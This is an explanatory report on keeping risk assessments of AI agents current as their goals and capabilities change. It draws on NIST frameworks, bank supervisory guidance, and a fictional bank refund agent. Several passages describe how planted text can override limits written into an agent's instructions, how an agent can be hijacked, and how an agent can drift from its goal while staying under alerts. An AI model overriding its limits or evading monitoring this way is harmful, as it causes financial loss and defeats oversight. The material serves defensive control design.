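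The conclusion holds only if the change affects the risk. An agent that moves from one customer's invoice to another's has a new context but the same risks. A general description, such as "reads invoices and cannot make payments", can also stay accurate through thousands of subgoals, provided that the agent's credentials enforce it. An assessment of this kind sets operating limits, which are the range of conditions and actions for which the organisation has assessed and approved the system. The assessment becomes outdated when the agent goes outside that range or, as with the billing agent, when someone expands what the agent can do without repeating the assessment.

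NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) warns that measuring risk early in a system's life may give different results from measuring it later, and that latent risks may grow "as AI systems adapt and evolve". It also warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. NIST addresses these limits of assessment by calling for assessments to be repeated.

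### Whether iteration can keep up

NIST intends organisations to repeat the assessment. It says they may perform the functions in any order once a governance structure is in place, and that the process "should be iterative". It also expects them to keep applying the Map function as context, capabilities and risks evolve. A company that completed Map for an agent that answers questions, and did not return to it when the agent could issue refunds, was not following the framework.

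This reply is convincing as a reading of the text. Whether it works in practice depends on timing. Let r be the number of actions an agent takes per hour, d the hours until someone notices a change, w the hours until reviewers meet, and a the hours they need to decide and apply their decision. The number of actions the agent takes under an outdated assessment is

N = r × (d + w + a)

An agent that acts every ten seconds, day and night, takes 360 actions an hour (r = 360). If its oversight committee meets every 30 days, a change at a random moment comes an average of 15 days before the next meeting. Even if someone notices the change at once and the committee decides instantly when it meets, the agent takes an average of 129,600 actions in the meantime. An emergency meeting within two hours would reduce that to at most 720. Most of these actions may be harmless, but the committee cannot stop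 the harmful ones before it meets.

The formula assumes that the agent runs with a change in place while reviewers decide on it, but many changes can wait. When an engineer wants to connect a payment system or a manager wants to rewrite the goal, the company can hold the change until the reviewers have met. Until then, the agent continues under the old assessment, which is still accurate, so N is zero. The delay gives staff a reason to bypass the process, so iteration by committee can work for changes that people propose only if the company can block unreviewed ones.

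A planted instruction or a new subgoal can take effect before the committee meets. The committee can therefore only set a rule in advance, for example that any refund above $50 goes to a person, and leave software to apply it when a case arises. NIST's text allows this, since a standing rule can be one of the mechanisms in Manage 2.4 and part of safe failure in Measure 2.6. The committee then revises the rule using evidence from many cases. NIST similarly suggests that organisations recalibrate their risk tolerances in light of monitoring results.

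When an agent departs from its goal gradually, each action looks plausible, so a check on individual actions may pass all of them. In a slower review, a person who reads a month's refunds together could see the pattern, but the agent may have done a lot of damage by then.

Standing rules still need a number or boundary, which depends on the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST concedes that a risk-management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" in some contexts where the difficulties of specifying that tolerance remain unresolved. For example, a company that cannot say how many mistaken refunds it will accept has no basis for setting a limit of $50 rather than $500.

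### Outcomes without prescribed controls

A separate criticism is that NIST lists outcomes without prescribing controls. It tells an organisation that its system should fail safely, but not whether this requires a spending cap, a human approver or an automatic shutdown. Two banks can both report achieving Measure 2.6 even if one has tested its agent against a hundred simulated failures and the other has only described possible failures in a paragraph.

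This makes it hard for outsiders to compare systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes an industry with no shared language for validating or benchmarking the reliability of agents, where customers, boards and examiners rely on what the deploying institution reports about itself. When US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI. The OCC's November guidance does address agents but sets no required safeguards.

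The omission is deliberate. NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and it defers to the rules a sector already has. The Playbook, its companion collection of suggested actions, invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them. There is a good case for this approach. A $50 refund limit makes sense for a billing agent but not for an agent that writes software. A list of mandatory controls from January 2023 would also have dated quickly. The examples of AI methods in Map 2.1 are classifiers, generative models and recommenders, with no mention of agents.

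The defence explains why NIST left controls out of this document, and organisations can take them from catalogues such as SP 800-53, which the next section discusses. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about comparison. Without a threshold or a required test, an organisation judges itself against a standard it chose, and a customer has little reason to rely on the result. More detailed controls would not fix outdated assessments either, since a company can apply an excellent catalogue to an old description of its agent.

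### UC Berkeley's profile for agents

NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it revises the framework. Meanwhile, outside groups have proposed extensions for agents. The most detailed is the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four co-authors published in February 2026 through UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. It keeps NIST's four functions and adds practices for agents under each.

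PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that Madkour and colleagues define six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person controls the system directly, to L5, where the user only observes. At L4 and L5, they call for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions. They would also have organisations write policies on delegated authority, access to tools and the agent's ability to create subgoals, a topic NIST's twelve outcomes do not cover.

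Several of the additions deal with change. Testers would compare an agent's performance with its past results, and would simulate partial system failures, tight deadlines and sudden changes in the environment. They would also assess capabilities in combination, because an agent's risk can exceed the sum of the risks of its separate functions. This would have caught the problem with the billing agent, whose access to payments became more dangerous once it had a goal it could meet by paying. An agent would shut down automatically if it reached data outside its authorised scope or crossed a risk threshold. Staff could withdraw a single capability instead of stopping the whole agent, and would investigate the cause before switching it back on.

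For human oversight under Map 3.5, the profile suggests checkpoints after a set period of unsupervised activity, after a set number of calls to other software, or when the agent requests something outside its predefined scope. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that such checkpoints come too late, because an agent can search, retrieve data and delegate work in one continuous run before it reaches the threshold. The essay calls for authorisation before sensitive actions instead. It also argues that the profile relies on permissions fixed in advance, while acknowledging that an agent's scope can expand and contract.

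The first objection is right about time limits and counts. A checkpoint at the fiftieth call comes after 49 calls have taken effect, and any of them may have been harmful. The objection is less convincing about requests outside the agent's scope, since the software can hold such a request until a person answers. The second objection also applies to the essay's own remedy, which is to compare each action with approved boundaries as the agent works, because somebody has to write those boundaries beforehand. The essay's author also has a stake in the comparison, having published a rival catalogue of 48 controls.

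Madkour and colleagues admit that many techniques for measuring agents' risks are underdeveloped, and that agents can act faster and in greater volume than people can directly review. Neither PPC Land nor the Stanford essay describes a trial of the profile in a working organisation. The profile gives deployers many more tasks than NIST does, without evidence of how much harm they would prevent.

### A framework still to be built

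In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues set out an agenda for the whole field of AI security. The lead authors work at the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND. They consider NIST's framework a strong foundation but say it offers too little detail on "ongoing, stateful decision-making in changing environments", meaning decisions that build on what the agent remembers and has already done. They recommend a separate, compatible risk-management framework for agents and sketch its main components.

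Their most useful addition for a changing system is to tie review to what an agent becomes able to do. Audits, reviews or containment would follow when an agent gains the power to write to disk, alter system settings, reach sensitive interfaces or create further agents. This supplies the trigger that Govern 1.5 lacks. The telephone company would have reviewed its agent on the day it connected the payment system, regardless of the review schedule. The manager's new instruction would not have triggered a review, because it gave the agent no new ability.

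The agenda also calls for records that link each action to the agent's configuration, its authority and the supervision in place at the time. These records let investigators reconstruct which version of a changing system caused harm and whether anyone had approved it, but they do not keep an assessment current. Before deployment, testers would examine whole sequences of actions, not just the final output, under conflicting goals, incomplete information and interference by an attacker.

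No working version of this framework exists yet. Gekker and colleagues list building a prototype, along with simulated environments for testing agents, as a project for others. They rank the project tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness, based on a workshop of 14 experts and seven later interviews about the effort each project would need. One co-author co-founded a company that develops oversight tools for agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that company's market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The rankings are reasonable evidence that specialists want such a framework, but not that it would work.

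### NIST's plan for critical infrastructure

NIST's own extension is at an earlier stage. The concept note *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines a profile for power, water and other critical infrastructure. Its examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested guardrails, robots with fail-safe controllers, and systems that gradually reduce their functions in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors.

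The note also gives the example of monitoring systems for industrial plants, which operators would watch for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity". This idea addresses the criticism about outdated assessments more directly than anything in the 2023 Core. The operator establishes the range of conditions in which the system's test results hold, then checks whether the system is still within it. For a water plant, the range might cover pressure, temperature and flow rate, which instruments can measure. No such instrument exists for an agent's goal, and Sheh and Stanley do not explain how an operator would verify a range of goals or notice when an agent had left it.

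Safe failure matters more in these sectors because people may have less chance to correct a mistake. In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect AI to gradually displace human workers and leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. They contrast a faulty model at a bank, which may produce an unnecessary fraud alert, with a faulty control system at a utility, which may cut off power or water. The company using the billing agent can reverse a bad refund the next morning, but a utility may have to rely on its system to reach a safe state without human help.

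The concept note contains aims and examples but no specific controls or test results. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites infrastructure operators and suppliers to join a group that will help develop the profile. A water company that wants to deploy an agent before the profile is finished has to choose the verified range itself and work out how to make the agent stop at the edge of that range.

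## From a governance decision to a working control

An outcome such as "the system can fail safely" is too vague for a program to apply. Someone has to turn it into a rule specific enough for software or an employee to follow, and put that rule where the agent cannot avoid it. The table shows the eight steps this takes at a fictional bank whose agent refunds fees the bank charged by mistake.

| Step | What the bank produces | The refund agent | A common failure |
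|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The amount of harm it accepts | At most $2,500 a month in refunds it did not owe | The board records a "low appetite for AI risk" but no amount |
| Written policy | A rule for staff and systems | The agent refunds only mistaken fees | The policy tells agents to "act responsibly" |
| Control objective | A result that someone can check | Every refund matches a fee on the same account | The objective covers the agent's replies but not its payments |
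| Control | A safeguard, often from a catalogue | The payment system checks each refund | Staff choose a safeguard that the agent can bypass |
| Parameters | The safeguard's settings | $50 a refund and $5,000 a day | Staff copy the numbers from another system |
| Enforcement point | The place where software allows or blocks an action | The payment system | The limit appears only in the agent's instructions |
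| Evidence | Tests and records | The payment system rejects a $51 test refund | Engineers test once, before launch |
| Owner | A named person with authority over the control | The head of payment operations | A committee owns the limit, and nobody can change it on a Sunday |

### Where the steps go wrong

A rule is testable if two people who read the record of an action would agree on whether the action broke it. "Refund no more than $50" is testable, but "Act responsibly" is not, because two sensible reviewers could disagree about the same refund and nothing in the record would settle it. The bank can still use "Act responsibly" to tell employees what it cares about, but not to trigger an alert or block a payment.

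Some policies are partly testable. A bank that promises to treat customers fairly can compare refund rates between groups of customers with similar complaints. A gap gives staff a reason to investigate, though it does not prove unfairness. The bank could also have a second AI model judge each action against the vague policy, but that model can make mistakes too.

*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, treats a policy against unsanctioned tools as only an instruction. It holds that governance also requires auditable evidence that people follow the instruction and a defined consequence when they do not. By that standard, a bank with only the first two rows of the table in place has not yet governed its agent.

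Losses within each agent's tolerance can also add up to more than the bank would accept. Twelve agents, each with a tolerance of $2,500 a month, could lose the bank $30,000 a month without any owner exceeding a limit. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft of 22 October, recommends feeding the risk registers of separate technology teams into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. Senior managers could then see the total and decide whether to accept it.

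The choice of enforcement point matters most when an agent's context changes. A limit in the agent's instructions works only if the model still has the text and follows it. An attacker's planted text can override the limit, and a summary of a long task can omit it. A $50 limit in the payment system applies whatever the agent has read, but it protects the bank only if the agent has no other way to move money. If the agent can also credit an account through the customer service software, the limit does not cover those credits.

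The bank could test the limit by trying to break it with a $51 refund, two refunds for one fee and a batch that exceeds the daily total, and repeat these tests after every change to the agent or the payment system. It should also send a valid refund, because a payment system that rejected everything would pass the other tests. The owner needs the authority to act on the results. An engineer can maintain the limit, but someone who answers for the bank's losses has to decide whether it should be $50 or $500.

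### Selecting and tailoring controls from SP 800-53

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) supplies a catalogue of safeguards for the fourth step. A federal agency first rates the potential harm from each of three losses, confidentiality, integrity and availability, as low, moderate or high. The highest rating determines the baseline set of controls. If a loss of integrity, such as a false payment record, would do moderate harm and the other two losses would do little, the agency starts from the moderate baseline.

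The agency then tailors the set. It can remove a control that does not apply, substitute another that gives comparable protection, add controls for unusual risks and fill in the values that NIST leaves blank. A private bank has no general duty to follow this process, but it can use the controls. Five of them are especially relevant to an agent that changes after deployment.

*Access enforcement* (AC-3) makes the system apply approved authorisations. It can stop the refund agent from opening a mortgage file, but it does not check whether a permitted refund is sensible.

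*Least privilege* (AC-6) applies to agents because it covers software that acts for a user as well as users. It limits access to what the task requires, so a new objective can make existing permissions excessive even if nobody has changed them.

Under *audit logging*, the agency chooses which events to record (AU-2) and records what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved (AU-3). An agent's log entry might show a successful $40 refund at 14:02 under the agent's credentials. It would not necessarily show which version of its instructions the agent was following, so the agency has to add a field for that.

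*Configuration change control* (CM-3) requires a review of proposed changes, but the agency decides which types of change the control covers. If the agency includes program code and model versions but omits instructions, a manager can rewrite the agent's goal without a review.

*Continuous monitoring* (CA-7) requires a strategy that sets what to measure and how often. Despite its name, it allows an agency to run some checks only once a quarter. That may be often enough for a password policy, but an agent can issue thousands of refunds between quarterly checks.

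Least privilege and configuration change control first appear in the moderate baseline, so a system rated low starts without them. An agency should consider adding both to any agent that can act on other systems, because they are the controls that deal most directly with growing powers and changed goals.

NIST distinguishes a control's functionality, or the strength of what it does, from its assurance, or how much confidence the organisation can have in it. A payment limit that nobody has tested may be strong, but it provides little assurance. Buying a safeguard completes the fourth step in the table but not the seventh.

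### NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile

An overlay could save each organisation from having to tailor the catalogue for agents on its own. NIST is developing a set called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which is planned to include overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. The outline NIST published in January 2026 was only a draft, so a deployer using it would still have to do most of the tailoring.

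An overlay would help most by specifying details that matter for agents and are otherwise left open. A single-agent overlay could put instructions, tools and stored memory under change control. A multi-agent overlay could require logs to show which agent passed a task to which, and with what authority. Neither overlay could set a refund limit, because that depends on how much a particular bank can afford to lose.

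NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to AI in a draft called the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). NIST's page on the profile lists three areas of focus: the cybersecurity of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI. For the refund agent, these would cover an attacker who hijacks it, a fraudster who uses AI to write convincing refund requests, and AI software that looks for either.

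NIST has closed the comment period on the preliminary draft and lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". It held working sessions in April and May 2026 on the profile's contents, technical detail and usability. Because the draft is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework, it helps an organisation choose and rank security outcomes but does not specify the settings of individual controls.

### Setting the refund agent's limits

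The fictional bank starts with two tolerances. It accepts up to $2,500 a month in refunds it did not owe, and up to $10,000 in payments from a single sudden failure before staff stop the agent.

The agent issues an average of 120 refunds a day, worth $25 each. In tests on past cases, 2% of its refunds went to customers whose fees were correct. If mistaken refunds are the same size as valid ones, the expected loss over 30 days is

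30 × 120 × $25 × 0.02 = $1,800

This is within the monthly tolerance. The agent pays out $90,000 a month, so the bank can accept an error rate of up to $2,500 ÷ $90,000, or about 2.8%.

None of the bank's routine fees exceeds $50, so the payment system rejects any refund above that amount and the agent passes the case to an employee. The payment system also checks that the fee exists and has not already been refunded, and that the refund is no larger than the fee. The agent decides whether the fee was a mistake, because the payment system cannot check that.

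The bank limits refunds to $5,000 a day to keep any one failure within $10,000. Staff commit to responding to an alert within 12 hours. The daily total resets at midnight, so those 12 hours can span two days at most and use up two daily limits. Refunds come to $3,000 on an ordinary day and reached $4,400 on the busiest day of the past year, so the limit should rarely delay a valid refund.

*Alert threshold.* Refunds peaked at $400 in an hour over the past year, so the bank sets an alert at $600 in any 60 minutes. A faulty agent that paid $50 every ten seconds would trigger the alert in two minutes and reach the daily limit in about 17. The alert prompts staff to fix the cause, but they might not respond for hours, so the daily limit caps the loss.

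*Permitted tools.* The agent can read the fee schedule and the transactions on the account in question, refund a fee to the account that paid it, write to the customer, and hand the case to an employee. It cannot change account details, edit the fee schedule, or send money elsewhere.

Each log entry records the time, case, account, fee and amount, and the fee rule the agent relied on. It also records the model and instruction versions, the tool and credentials used, whether the payment system allowed the refund, and the name of any employee who approved it.

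Staff recheck 200 randomly chosen refunds a month to see whether the error rate has risen. A sample of that size would reveal a jump to 10%, but the bank would need a much larger sample to tell whether the rate was just inside its tolerance or just outside. Among 200 refunds, there would be about four mistakes at an error rate of 2% and five or six at 2.8%, and chance alone can easily produce a difference that small.

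### The same limits under a new objective

A marketing manager now adds a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Use refunds to keep customers who may close their accounts." The model, tools and limits stay the same. The agent can meet the new goal by refunding fees that were charged correctly, and the payment system accepts these refunds because the fees exist and nobody has refunded them.

| Parameter | Original basis | After the change |
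|---|---|---|
| $2,500 monthly tolerance | The cost of mistaken refunds | Refunding correct fees is now intentional, so the bank needs a budget and a measure of customers kept |
| 2% error rate | Past cases in which each fee was either right or wrong | The tests contain no correct answer to whether a refund would keep a customer |
| $50 per refund | The largest routine fee | The limit still caps each payment, but has no connection to the value of keeping a customer |
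| $5,000 a day | Half the tolerance for one failure | The limit still caps each day, but losses can continue for weeks |
| $600 hourly alert | The busiest hour of mistaken-fee refunds | Nobody knows what a normal hour looks like |
| Permitted tools | What an employee needs to check a fee | The agent cannot see who is likely to leave, and giving it that data creates new privacy risks |
| Log fields | The fee rule behind each refund | No field records why the agent chose this customer |

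The agent could now pay $5,000 a day to customers the bank owed nothing. Over 30 days it could pay $150,000, or 60 times the original monthly tolerance, without exceeding any limit. If the agent spread the payments evenly, they would average $208 an hour, well below the alert threshold. When the bank set its $10,000 limit on a single failure, it assumed that an alert would prompt staff to act. Without an alert, only the monthly sample or someone reading the accounts would reveal the loss.

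The change also creates a risk that none of the parameters covers. The agent now chooses which customers deserve a favour, and its choices may disadvantage some groups. The old task also allowed unfair treatment, but the bank could compare each decision with the fee schedule.

Change control could have prevented this if the bank had listed the agent's instructions among the items that require review. Reviewers would then have had to recalculate the limits before the new sentence took effect. Access enforcement would not have prevented it, because every refund used an approved permission. The daily limit is still useful because without it the agent could spend far more than $5,000 before anyone noticed.

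### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

The OCC's guidance gives examiners a way to question a bank about each of these steps. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, announced this framework on 4 November. It groups sixteen components under six pillars, and human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two.

| Pillar | Subject | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
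| Risk | Consequences of an unfit output or action | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Prevention of unauthorised or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human oversight (in the loop and on the loop) |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency; human oversight (in the loop and on the loop) |
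| Resilience | Detection of failures and recovery from them | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The purpose component comes closest to a usable specification. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, and which actions it could take. The bank may also document when a person must review the agent's work or suspend the agent. It may do this before deployment and again after a material change.

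Much therefore depends on which changes the bank regards as material. The marketing manager added one sentence and no permissions, so an IT department could reasonably class the change as minor, but its effect on the refund limits made it one of the largest changes anyone could have made. The privacy component deals with this most plainly. Morrison Foerster says a bank may revisit its privacy arrangements when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. A bank could apply the same four triggers to its spending limits.

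Other components also apply to systems that change. Performance monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The refund agent's 2% error rate is an average, so it would reveal little about a single afternoon when the agent paid every refund requested. Cybersecurity may treat the range of an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker can exploit. Operational resilience may cover outside agents that contact the bank through its ordinary channels, such as a customer's AI assistant requesting a refund.

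The OCC distinguishes two types of human oversight. In "human-in-the-loop" oversight, a person approves an action before it takes effect. In "human-on-the-loop" oversight, someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene actively monitors the system. The refund agent has human-in-the-loop oversight for refunds above $50. Below that amount, it has a weak form of human-on-the-loop oversight, because a payment takes ten seconds and the person monitoring it, who may take 12 hours to respond, can do little about it.

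The framework also includes illustrative risk tiers based on consequences, human oversight and the transfer of agency to the system. When assessing a use, a bank may also consider whether it can reverse the agent's decisions, how sensitive the data is, how far the agent's permissions extend and which other systems depend on the agent.

This basis works well for the refund agent. The agent used to decide whether a fee matched a schedule, and it now decides who receives the bank's money and why. The bank has transferred more agency to it and the possible losses are larger, so there is a good case for a higher tier. A classification based on the model's sophistication would have stayed the same, because the technology is identical.

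Counting human oversight in the classification can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the bank assigns one employee to approve all 120 daily refunds. The agent may then qualify for a lower tier and lighter controls, but if the employee approves everything without reading it, the risk has barely changed. The bank can avoid this error by first classifying the use as if it had no oversight, then counting only oversight that it has tested.

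According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks also don't need to define a separate risk appetite for AI, so the refund agent's $2,500 can come out of an existing tolerance for operational losses. Lawyers still expect the framework to shape examinations. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports a lawyer's advice to review controls along with vendor contracts and incident plans, particularly where agents can change account records or make transactions.

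The OCC supervises only part of the industry. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. More federal work may follow, since the OCC (2026) said in its bulletin on model risk that banking agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including AI agents. For now, an examiner can ask why the refund limit is $50, but the OCC has given neither the examiner nor the bank a figure to compare it with.

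### Software built around NIST's functions

Some engineers have tried to build the whole sequence into software. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform that assigns components to each of the four functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The platform runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many computers.

For Govern, the platform runs only programs with a verified digital signature and makes its components prove their identity to one another. A language model translates laws and company rules into code that the platform can enforce. For Map, the Tool-Gateway handles every outside web request, database query and file operation, while a directory lists the agents and their capabilities. For Measure, one program looks for unusual behaviour and another produces security signals designed for scoring. For Manage, a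 "shadow" agent re-examines another agent's plans before they take effect. A governing agent then decides whether to track a problem, raise an alert or quarantine the agent responsible.

The gateway is the design's most useful feature for the refund agent because every payment route passes through it, so the bank can enforce its rules in one place. The platform also issues short-lived credentials for individual actions, which limits what a hijacked agent can do with them. Translating rules into code is riskier. If the language model turned "refund mistaken fees" into "refund any fee on the account", the platform would consistently enforce the wrong rule. The bank would still need someone to compare the code with the policy and test it on cases where the two might differ.

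Huang and colleagues call AAGATE a "testable blueprint" and describe their choice of supporting frameworks as a "strong, defensible hypothesis". Both descriptions are apt, because assigning a component to each function shows that the design is complete, but not that it reduces losses. To judge that, a bank would need to know how many bad refunds passed the gateway, how many good ones it delayed, and how the results compared with those of a plain spending limit. The platform can also produce cryptographic proofs that an agent stayed within its defined limits, but it could have produced them for the refund agent every day, even after the marketing manager's instruction.

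Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit shows how easily a mapping to a governance framework can overstate what software achieves. Microsoft's self-assessment, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026), rates the toolkit against the 19 categories that contain NIST's 72 outcomes, and lists 12 categories as fully addressed and seven as partially addressed. It counts Map 1, which concerns understanding a system's context, as fully addressed because the code can apply different rules in different settings, but the code cannot detect that a manager has changed the purpose of refunds. It also counts Govern 5 as fully addressed, citing risk classifiers and a detector for rogue agents, although Govern 5 is about engaging with the people and organisations involved in or affected by an AI system.

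Microsoft states that the document is neither a certification nor an outside audit, and tells organisations to carry out their own assessments. In its published speed tests, checking a single rule typically takes 0.011 milliseconds. This is good evidence that a bank can check every refund quickly enough, but not that the rule is right. The toolkit has "strict", "permissive" and "audit" modes, so a bank should confirm that a rule blocks refunds before listing it as a preventive control. The gaps Microsoft acknowledges include the lack of any measure of bias or fairness. The bank would need such a measure once its agent began choosing which customers to favour.

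## Approving a range of change in advance and reassessing beyond it

One added sentence made the bank's assessment of its refund agent obsolete. If the bank repeated the whole assessment after every edit, its reviewers would spend much of their time reviewing spelling corrections. Engineers and regulators in other fields handle this problem by assessing a range of conditions once and letting a system vary within it. The AI RMF calls for iteration without specifying when, whereas an organisation that states a range has to reassess when the system leaves it.

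The method has four steps:

1. The organisation describes a range of conditions and tests the system across it, including at the edges.
2. The system operates, and nobody needs a new approval while conditions stay within the range.
3. Staff or software detect that the system has left the range or is about to.
4. The system falls back to a state that is safe without the assessment, and the organisation reassesses before allowing it to go further.

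The approval holds while the system's conditions stay within the assessed range. It lapses when they move outside that range, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

A warning has to come early enough for the system to fall back before it leaves its approved range. If conditions approach the limit of that range at speed v, and noticing the warning and falling back take time d, the warning has to come at least v × d before the limit. For example, if a car is travelling at 30 metres a second and its driver needs ten seconds to take over, the car has to warn the driver at least 300 metres before the approved road ends. An AI agent can cross its limit in a single tool call, with no approach to detect, so software has to block the call instead.

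### Automated vehicles

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines an automated driving system's *operational design domain* in its standard J3016 as the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road types, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city at up to 45 miles an hour, except in heavy snow. Within that domain the car meets cyclists, roadworks and badly parked lorries that nobody listed in advance, and it needs no new approval for any of them.

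An automated car that cannot or should not continue its trip, for instance because it is leaving the conditions it was designed for, has to reach a *minimal risk condition*. The driving automation standard J3016 describes this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3 automation, the system prompts a driver to take over. At Level 4, it has to reach that state without help. An agent that runs overnight is closer to Level 4, because nobody is there to take over.

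An agent's fallback, the action it takes when something goes wrong, can also cause harm. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than staying stopped in the road. A deployer therefore has to test an agent's fallback in the situations that trigger it, including those in which the agent has misclassified what happened.

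### Medical devices

An operational design domain mainly allows for changes in a vehicle's surroundings. Manufacturers of AI medical devices also need to change the device itself, often repeatedly. Without advance approval, they might have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separately for each change (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued that August, describes how a manufacturer can have planned changes reviewed along with the device. The plan has three parts, shown here for imaginary software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays.

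- The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the software on images from two more makes of scanner.
- The *modification protocol* states how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. It might require the retrained software to find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a set of images kept out of training.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls those risks.

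Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained version without another submission, as long as it passes the plan's tests and keeps the device within its intended use. For example, the plan could allow the software to learn to read a new scanner's images, but not to become a tumour detector.

A plan of this kind suits an agent's model updates. The refund agent's bank could approve future versions of the same model in advance, if each one passes a fixed set of past cases and still hands over every refund above $50. Small increases in the error rate can add up if each update is compared only with the previous version. Suppose the plan allows an increase of up to 0.3 percentage points each time. Starting from 2.0%, three approved updates could bring the rate to 2.9%, above the 2.8% the bank can tolerate. If the bank instead compares each update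 with the version it originally assessed, no approved update can exceed 2.3% on those tests.

The same plan would not cover the marketing manager's instruction, because it changed what the agent was for.

### Federal information systems

Under NIST's SP 800-37, an official can replace a system's usual fixed-term approval with *ongoing authorisation*. The system must first have an ordinary authorisation, and the agency must have a monitoring programme that keeps the official informed about current risks. The official then reviews the system on two kinds of occasion.

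A *time-driven review* happens at an interval the agency sets. An *event-driven review* follows a development such as a new threat, a rise in the number of weaknesses found, or a significant change to the system or its surroundings. NIST's examples of changed surroundings include new core missions or business functions. If a federal tax office told its question-answering agent to also recover debts, the official would have good reason to review it, even though no software had changed.

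Event-driven and time-driven reviews make up for each other's weaknesses. An event-driven review can start on the day of the event, but only if someone recognises the event and reports it. If nobody does, a time-driven review can still catch the change, though only after a delay.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal consequences to changes beyond the assessed range only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products and AI for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

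The Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a *substantial modification* as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

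The Act has its own version of the predetermined plan for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. That could include an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next while its model stays the same, but the text is unclear on this. Providers can also plan for ordinary updates, since the definition of substantial modification excludes any change they foresaw in the assessment.

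How wide a range of changes to approve in advance is therefore partly a business decision. Schnurr (2026) calls it a strategic choice in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, because the scope of the first assessment determines who will have to pay for later ones. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in rules that exempt routine updates from reassessment, though the centre says its research is independent.

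Schnurr's examples show that a change can be hard to classify. In one, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants, and its personnel department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. No code or training data has changed, but different people may get interviews. Schnurr leaves open whether this is a substantial modification and asks regulators for guidance.

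In another example, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, and the third uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's vendor releases an update, covered by its change plan, that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The risk scores now have a slightly different meaning, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, but the risk to patients has changed.

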